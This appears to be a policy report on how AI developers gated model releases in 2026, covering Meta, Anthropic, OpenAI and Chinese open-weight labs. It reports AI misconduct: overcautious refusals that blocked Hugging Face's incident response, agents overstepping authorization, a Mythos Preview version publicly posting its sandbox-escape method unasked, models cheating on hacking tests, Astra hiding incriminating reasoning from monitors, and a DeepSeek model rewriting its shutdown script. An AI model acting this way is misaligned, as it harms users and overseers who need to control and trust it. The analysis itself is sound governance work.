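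A safety report should answer the question about retraining. In its framework, Meta promises to publish a report on every open or closed release the framework covers, in connection with the release, and to update it when a closed model becomes open. Meta had published reports on Muse Spark and two closely related releases. The latter two are covered in *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a mode that reasons for longer, and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. All of these reports concern models on Meta's own servers, so even a good result in them would not answer the retraining question. Neither Arab 48 nor TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* mentions a safety report for the open version or gives a fine-tuning result.

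Shortly before, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta again could not rule out High risk for chemical and biological misuse without protections, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Meta promised a full safety report "soon". The original Muse Spark had received the same biological finding, so the finding alone cannot explain why Meta opened a descendant of Muse Spark but kept Muse Wonder closed.

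### How far the two rules match

OpenAI's procedure for gpt-oss and Meta's 2026 framework are similar in form. Both companies test for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and both assume that people who download a model can retrain it.

| | OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Meta, 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Other dangers | Automated AI research, set aside as far from High | Loss of human control over AI |
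| Biological attacker | A novice making a known threat | Anyone from small, unskilled groups to well-resourced experts |
| Fixed baseline | The tools of 2021 | A world without general-purpose AI |
| Comparison with other open models | One of the two release questions | Required as context, with no stated effect on the decision |

The thresholds differ more than the table's headings suggest. Meta asks whether a model contributes substantially to any of several attacks, including one by experts who want to scale up a known agent. A model that was useless to beginners but saved those experts months of work could therefore count as High at Meta and not at OpenAI. Meta also includes large-scale scams in its cyber category, while OpenAI's test of gpt-oss concentrated on breaking into computers.

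The two companies did not arrive at this form entirely independently. Wallace and colleagues offered their method as guidance for other open releases eight months before Meta's new framework, and both companies used SecureBio's tests. But Meta had already written in 2025 that its tests would account for how a release might let people enhance a model, so it may not have taken the idea from OpenAI.

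OpenAI and Meta differ more in the evidence behind their release decisions than in their rules. OpenAI published a paper on what its open model could do after hostile retraining. Its conclusion may be wrong, but the paper gives enough detail for outsiders to see how OpenAI reached it and to dispute the safety margin. Meta's April report covers a closed model and doesn't address retraining.

### Safety reasons and business reasons

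Both companies published a weaker model and kept a stronger one. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss was generally less capable than o3, and Meta opened a version of Muse Spark while keeping Muse Wonder for its own services. Either caution or profit could explain this, and the pattern can't show which mattered more. The stronger model is more dangerous, but it is also the one customers will pay for.

The timing at Meta fits the commercial explanation slightly better. According to Fortune (2026), Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company announced in August that it would open it. Meta released the open version's weights in October, by which time it had a better model to sell, Muse Wonder. Meta could also have used the delay for the extra safety training, or to watch how people used the hosted version first.

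In October, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology "for reasons related to security and performance", in TechCentral.ie's paraphrase of a Bloomberg report. He also expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted the center of their development to stay in the United States. In an August essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed rivalry with Chinese open models. That rivalry gives Meta a reason to release open models that is unrelated to whether a particular model is safe.

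Publishing a model's weights also leaves Meta with fewer records of how people use it, which is both a commercial disadvantage and a safety problem. Futurum Group notes that Meta can collect requests and answers from some API users as training data, but receives nothing from people who run a downloaded model. Those records would also have helped Meta notice someone using the model to plan an attack.

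## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: limited access because of cyber capability

OpenAI and Meta kept the weights of their strongest models private but still let the public use those models. In April 2026, Anthropic went further and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but kept its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Both companies feared that their model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks with little human help.

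### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for zero-days before announcing the model on April 7. It found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three cases that developers had since fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

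Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, but writing an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in, is closer to an attack. Mythos Preview was also much better at this than the older Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that when it turned this exercise into a formal test, almost every successful run used the same two flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's machine.

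Outside testers, whom the system card does not name, had Mythos Preview attack simulated networks. It was the first leading model to complete an attack on a simulated company, a task the testers estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed on a network that imitated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The simulated networks had no active defenders. The testers concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly protected company networks on its own, and they expected it to do better with a larger computing budget.

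Anthropic expected other developers, some of which might be careless, to have similar models soon, so it set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

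The head start helps only if fixes reach users before attackers get a comparable model, and the 10,000 flaws discovered have not necessarily been fixed. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In ExploitBench, a test OpenAI later gave to Astra, the model receives the fix for a known flaw and has to write an exploit. Astra got full marks, although OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. If such models were widely used, people who are slow to install updates would be in more danger than they are now.

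Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It planned to first develop filters for the most dangerous answers, try them on a less capable Opus model, and then release other Mythos-class models. It made that wider release with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On October 6, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify for weaker filters. All three include Claude Mythos 5.1, and the Glasswing partners are to move to the Specialized Access level.

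### The basis for Anthropic's decision

Anthropic's policy still had no threshold for cyber capability, and a footnote in the system card confirms that the decision to limit access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low for the dangers that the policy does cover. It concluded that Mythos Preview was below the higher biology threshold, and that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. For known weapons, it relied on filters, as it had since Claude Opus 4. The policy would therefore have let Anthropic sell the model to everyone. Anthropic restricted access because of the model's results on cyber tests, reasoning that abilities so useful to defenders could also speed up attacks. Under Anthropic's separate compliance framework for regulators, $1 billion in financial damage counts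 as catastrophic, and a large cyberattack could well cause that much. But Anthropic does not cite that framework in its account of the release decision either.

The footnote started an argument on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disputed the claim that the policy had failed to gate the model. The commenter's more charitable reading was that Anthropic had found a specific danger and dealt with it separately, because it was not the general kind of danger that the policy addresses. Both readings can be correct, since the policy did not gate Mythos Preview and Anthropic restricted it anyway. But a single cautious decision is not a substitute for a rule, because the company could decide differently about an equally capable model next year.

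Limited access also makes it harder to say when a release happens. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. It did so on April 7, but many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that the discussion was late. The best defense it can offer for Anthropic is that only the access given to 40 additional organizations on April 7 counted as public deployment, a distinction it calls unprincipled. If access widens in steps, a policy has to specify which step triggers each duty.

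### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI did have a written threshold for cyber. Its Critical level has no equivalent at Anthropic or Google, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity, and write working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
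- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached this level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent (a model that acts through software tools). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covered.

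The threshold was only one cause of the delay. OpenAI had already stopped some training because of the Hugging Face incident in July. A spokesperson said Astra was some weeks late partly because "everything was paused" afterwards (Forlini, 2026: *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). It is hard to know how long OpenAI would have waited for the threshold alone.

After earlier doubt, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser and run its own commands. After the experts noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections, Astra adapted its attack to the official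 version in another 12 hours. In an operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

An outside evaluator, Irregular, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This casts some doubt on whether Astra meets a threshold about well-protected systems. OpenAI and Irregular may have used "hardened" differently, and OpenAI has not specified how many systems count as "many". OpenAI could have cited these results to rate Astra only High, but it took the more cautious reading.

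OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model with a Critical finding if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company decides whether they do. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, one or two of every 20 such requests would still get past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also relies on filters, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, and monitoring that can stop the model partway through a task. It judged these safeguards sufficient and began the release on September 3.

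### What each group received

| | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General public | No access | The model, with advanced cyber work refused |
| Selected organizations | About 50 at first, for cybersecurity only | A small group of testers who can use the advanced cyber abilities |
| Planned next step | Better filters, then wider release of similar models | Advanced cyber work for more vetted defenders |
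| Written cyber threshold | None | Critical |

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the public version of Astra won't write a proof-of-concept exploit, which researchers use to show that a flaw is real. The testers include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which ones. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak program for cyber defenders would get Astra first, and that paying customers and software developers would get the restricted version within days. Users complained, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

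OpenAI planned to extend advanced cyber work to a Daybreak tier called Blue, but being in a defenders' program does not guarantee much help. In August, Blue gave members GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer filters, while a second tier, Red, offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in testing the ordinary model answered 1.5 percent of advanced cyber requests, the Blue version 2 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95 percent. Removing the outer filters changed little, presumably because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse. The help defenders get therefore depends mostly on how OpenAI trained the version they use.

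Anthropic withheld the whole model, while OpenAI withheld one set of abilities. This doesn't show that Anthropic was more cautious, because a company can sell a model's other abilities only if it trusts its filters to block the dangerous ones. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber filters since February, when it first released a model that it treated as High in cyber. Anthropic had classifiers that could spot suspicious cyber requests, but in April it did not yet consider its safeguards good enough for the public to use a model like Mythos Preview.

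The model of cyber risk developed by Anterola and colleagues shows what a restriction is supposed to achieve. They multiply the harm expected from public access through an API by an exposure factor for the kind of release:

expected harm = exposure factor × expected harm with public API access

The exposure factor is 1 for a public API, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights. The researchers put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose public access to a model would raise that cost by 1 percent, or $5 billion, and restricting it to vetted users would cut exposure to a twentieth. The expected harm would then fall to $250 million, and defenders would still get much of the benefit. The researchers present all their values as illustrative and say the evidence is weakest on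 how well restrictions work. But the formula explains why two companies with different rules might both choose limited access for the same kind of ability.

Under Anthropic's policy, Astra would have faced no cyber restriction. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's threshold. It found flaws in every major operating system and browser almost entirely on its own, which comes close to the threshold's first condition, but the outside testers saw it fail against a fully patched sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar decisions in 2026 without having agreed on how much cyber capability justifies limiting access.

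### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization or for reporting its work to users. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, but Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

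Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent needs a file that it has no permission to open. It could give up, ask the user, or search the computer's memory for somebody else's password and use it to open the file. The same model may be able to do all three. A capability test measures whether the model can get the file when told to, but OpenAI was concerned about what GPT-6.1 Astra would do when nobody had told it to break a rule.

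The decision to keep GPT-6 Astra's successor from the public concerned its behavior. OpenAI had released Astra itself at the Critical level less than four weeks earlier, so great cyber ability alone would not have prevented a release, and Jain mentioned no new dangerous ability when explaining the decision. Capability still matters, because an agent that ignores limits is much more dangerous if it can break into hardened systems. *Path to Astra* treats unauthorized action by the model itself as one of two ways a Critical model could cause severe harm.

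Limiting access is a poor way to prevent harm from overeager agents. Vetting keeps out people who want to do harm, but an overeager agent can cause harm even when its user is honest. Trusted defenders may even be the riskiest users, because they work on important systems and give their tools wide access to them.

Anthropic had faced a similar problem with Mythos Preview and decided differently. An early version passed a 24-hour review of its behavior before the company let staff use it widely. Early versions then caused a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher testing the model asked it to escape from a sandbox, and it went on to post details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first used them. It changed the training, saw no such severe incidents in the final version, and gave that version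 to partners because it thought the benefits for defense justified the remaining risk. It also urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

The failed review shows why a gate on behavior is hard to build. A run of good behavior does not prove that a model will always behave well. OpenAI tempted its models with opportunities to cheat on very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, cheated in 56 percent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A model with no lapses in 300 tests could still lapse in almost 1 percent of cases. If users gave it a million similar tasks a day, it could lapse nearly 10,000 times. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its system card warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

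OpenAI found that monitoring, which might catch what tests miss, was also becoming harder. One of its main methods is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

OpenAI has a written definition of Critical cyber ability, but Jain gave no figure for the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same test by much. Approving the model would also have been awkward at the time. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Holding the model back was probably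 right on the evidence OpenAI described, but that decision doesn't show what the company would do in the next borderline case.

### Publicity, price and chosen partners

Sceptics see a commercial advantage in these restrictions. Mint points out that Anthropic built and tested Mythos Preview, and benefits if people think the model is brilliant. The company's annualized revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay about five times the price of Opus. OpenAI also has a financial interest because, according to Forlini, it regards sales of defensive cyber tools as a critical source of revenue. A model too dangerous for the public appeals to security departments.

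The fixed flaws are good evidence that the ability was real. Maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux could check Anthropic's reports against their own code. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let others confirm later that it had the details in April. OpenAI had no comparable evidence for GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of general caution, while public access to Mythos would have given attackers exploits for nearly all software.

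Mint also takes reassurance from the partners, especially Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI. This is weaker evidence, because Google has a lot of software to protect and had reason to join even if it thought Anthropic was exaggerating somewhat. OpenAI's later findings are stronger evidence. OpenAI is a rival with no reason to flatter Anthropic, and its own tests showed that its next model could also break into well-protected software.

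Independent programmers had noticed a change too. The Decoder reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said AI-generated security reports had been obviously wrong for months and then suddenly became good. This supports the claim that AI had become dangerous in cybersecurity. It also weakens the case for restricting one model, because if tools already on the market were producing good reports, attackers could use them too.

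Even if the danger is real, the companies may also have had a commercial motive for limiting access. Both gave up some sales, Anthropic by keeping its best model from ordinary customers and OpenAI by delaying Astra for weeks. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the attention and the security contracts made up for those lost sales.

The complaint about favored partners is harder to dismiss. Each company currently chooses which defenders get access to its model. Anthropic therefore decided who would be protected first, and most of its named launch partners were large companies. Smaller firms whose software has the same kinds of flaws had to wait. Anthropic did let maintainers of open-source software apply for access, and it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. Such a body would resemble the neutral board that researchers proposed in 2021 for staged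 releases.

"Defender" also describes some of them only loosely. Mint notes that the US government, one of Astra's testers, has long kept flaws secret so that it can use them against adversaries. Restrictions can block people who are plainly defending themselves. When Hugging Face was responding to the July attack, Anthropic's models refused to help, so it turned to a Chinese open model.

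## Chinese open-weight developers and the effect of one missing gate

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights Z.ai had published in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict only their own models. If Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba builds a similar model and publishes the weights, attackers can use that instead. How long the American restrictions work therefore depends partly on whether these developers have release gates too.

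### No gate, or an unpublished one

In 2024 Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework. That December, Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed their own industry safety commitments. Longterm Wiki summarizes a Carnegie Endowment analysis of how similar such promises had become to those of Western companies, and whether the similarity reflected real agreement.

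Despite the promises, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, still found no public safety framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud in late 2025.

Published safety test results were also rare. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study in which the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The companies included Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not Xiaomi. They had published safety results for 31 models, and for only nine of those by launch. The 3.6 percent figure may make the companies look worse than they are, because a small model from 2021 hardly needed a test for weapons knowledge. The delay matters more for open weights, because outsiders can't use late results to object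 before the weights are published.

A company may also test a model without telling the public. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of severe risks. Nobody outside the company knew what the evaluation covered or when it took place. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, pointed out that American companies publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. Experts cited by DIGITIMES say Chinese companies have less reason to publish because the authorities are watchful and bad news could damage market confidence.

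Outsiders can't tell a developer with no gate from one with a secret gate that every model passes. The difference becomes visible only when the developer delays a model, weakens it or keeps it closed. Even if a secret gate works, rivals can't rely on it because they don't know its threshold.

### The Shanghai framework

Chinese researchers published thresholds before most Chinese companies did. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, wrote a framework for assessing each danger by where the model is deployed, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible.

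Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the laboratory's framework to leading models, covering seven dangers that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and uncontrolled AI research. For each danger, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks an intolerable risk. A model past the yellow line needs stronger protections and controlled deployment, and one past the red line calls for a halt to development or deployment. Google's alert thresholds and critical capability levels have much the same form.

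The laboratory found no model past a red line, but it could not rule out that most models had passed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had similar doubts about their own models that summer and added protections. The laboratory could only recommend closer study, because its framework did not bind the companies whose models it tested.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

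Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so governments could test it without asking Z.ai. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model on its own servers and judged it probably the most capable open model at release (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available marks, compared with 38.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview.

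Z.ai had reported no results of its own for cyber ability or safeguards. It claimed that GLM-5.2 coded better than Opus 4.7 but not as well as Opus 4.8, but CAISI scored the model well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that the models could not have seen in training. Outside tests can therefore show that a model is less capable than its developer claims, as well as more dangerous.

GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on the stated intention than on the work itself, and attackers can leave their intentions out. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a known jailbreak, but CAISI had written those requests so that the bad purpose was obvious. The model refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without such a purpose. It also refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according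 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For open weights, the findings about ability matter more than either evaluation's results on refusals.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open models trail closed ones, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The main network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

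| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Similar to the best models from 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, from 5 months earlier |
| Main network attack | As far as Opus 4.5, from almost 7 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 7 months earlier |
| Cost of one long attempt (about $85 with Opus 4.5) | About $46 | About $1.19 |

AISI summarized the gap as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was not a leading model for cyber even when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the network attack. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and because a model that can hack may still stall if it can't manage a long task. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so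 it probably underestimated them slightly.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's lower price could offset some of the gap, since an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus 4.5. As with gpt-oss, the extra attempts would help more in searching published code than in attacking a live network.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. If the same gap had applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, a comparable open model would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict this timing from its results, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

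### Kimi K3 and the copying allegation

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. In a joint test covered in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI and AISI found K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber work but far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not block exploit development.

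On July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 with outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Quartz (2026) reports that he also accused the company of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand and of switching between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

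Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, as CyberScoop noted. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, publicly thanked him for speaking out, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had earlier attributed to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude about reasoning, coding, computer use and vision. If Anthropic traced them correctly, these exchanges are evidence that Moonshot had copied from Claude before, but not that it trained K3 on Fable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim.

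The public reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce. Its statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the US administration defended open weights even as it accused Moonshot of theft.

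If the allegation is true, others can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, even if its weights are secure. Filters may limit which abilities they can copy. A hosted model that refuses to write exploits gives them few examples of exploits to train on, which could be one reason K3 was weaker at cyber work than its general performance would suggest. The Decoder also raised distillation as a possible explanation.

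### Delays, removed abilities and a closed Qwen

In August, Chinese developers began to change their releases because of cyber risk. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it trailed them at writing exploits.

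*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT license, which places almost no restrictions on users. Like OpenAI in its staged release of GPT-2, Z.ai set a waiting period but did not say what result would have made it keep the weights private. The wait helped somewhat, because Z.ai warned organizations about flaws in their systems before publication. But two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and Project Glasswing's partners had already had months.

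By November, other companies had gone further, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

| Developer | Model | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Released it without weights |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced its offensive cyber ability |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced its cyber functions before release |

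These changes followed government pressure. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought new rules might be close. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models it considered "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. Published weights can be downloaded in any country, so an export ban would affect open models most. The companies may have feared misuse, but they also had a legal reason to act, and Alibaba had the usual commercial reason to keep its best model closed.

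OpenAI had achieved little by filtering the training data of gpt-oss, and Moonshot's attempt was also discouraging. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data but still produced a model only a few points below Claude Mythos 5 on an important benchmark. One benchmark can't show that the two models are equally dangerous. But finding flaws in software requires much the same knowledge as writing it well, so it may be hard to remove one ability without damaging the other.

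### DeepSeek's December policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published the clearest release gate of any Chinese developer. Its policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek rates a model at one of three levels for each danger, and the requirements get stricter as the model approaches the most capable ones available. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that rating each danger separately can catch a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at one dangerous task.

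If a model matches or exceeds the leading models in one of these areas, DeepSeek may withhold the weights unless it can document a margin of safety below its "red lines". It will also test such models with its online filters off, as someone who downloaded the weights would run them. A week earlier, Concordia AI had shown that a DeepSeek model in its tests tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with the provider's filters on and 40 percent with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

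DeepSeek assigns the three levels by comparing each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, so the baseline moves as other models improve. Suppose a model equals the best in the world at hacking in December and DeepSeek cannot document a safety margin. If rivals have moved ahead a year later, the same model could fall to a lower level with lighter requirements. That would make sense if defenders had also improved, but the comparison does not measure defenses. The red lines could provide a fixed limit, but DeepSeek documents its safety margin internally, so outsiders would have to trust its conclusion.

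DeepSeek drew on others' work in setting these limits. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories in the second version of the Shanghai framework. The Bulgarian news site Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on the judgment of safety experts and international discussion. DeepSeek has not yet announced that it will withhold any particular model.

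### The case for publishing

DeepSeek still intends to publish most of its models. It argues that open weights speed up research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 support the last point, since CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission or have to trust a special version supplied for testing. However, CAISI tested the model after publication, when Z.ai could no longer withhold the weights in response to the results.

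AISI also takes the benefits of open weights seriously. Some of its own safety research requires access to the weights, and users can depend on an open model because no company can change or withdraw it later.

Z.ai makes a more specific argument about security. It wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs "an open shield". Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offers to scan the code of open-source projects. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the July attack, which gives the argument some practical support.

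Still, Z.ai could scan other people's code on its own servers without publishing any weights. Hugging Face needed a model that would cooperate, and a hosted service with looser rules for defenders might also have provided one. Publishing weights gives the most additional help to defenders who can't get approval or can't let confidential data leave their computers.

Attackers benefit too. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. This shows that misuse happens, but not that the attacks would have failed without the model.

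### The unilateralist's curse

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyzed the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group of people who all want to do good, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. This can lead to harm even if the estimates are accurate on average.

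Suppose that publishing a certain model would do $84 million more harm than good. Five developers independently estimate the net benefit, and their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $100 million. Each developer has about a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The highest of the five estimates will on average be $116 million too high, so the most optimistic developer will typically expect a net benefit of $32 million.

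If the errors are independent, all five developers hold back with a probability of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67 percent

Shared judgment lowers this figure by an amount that depends on what the developers share. If all five follow one developer's estimate, the chance falls to 20 percent. If they each make an independent estimate and act on the average, it falls to about 3 percent, because their errors partly cancel out. Comparing evidence with a rival therefore lowers the chance much more than copying its conclusion does.

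The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the weakest gate.

| Rules at the five developers | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| All five wrongly pass the model 20 percent of the time | 67% |
| Four improve their gates and pass it 5 percent of the time | 35% |
| Four never pass it, and the fifth still does 20 percent of the time | 20% |
| Four never pass it, and the fifth has no gate | 100% |

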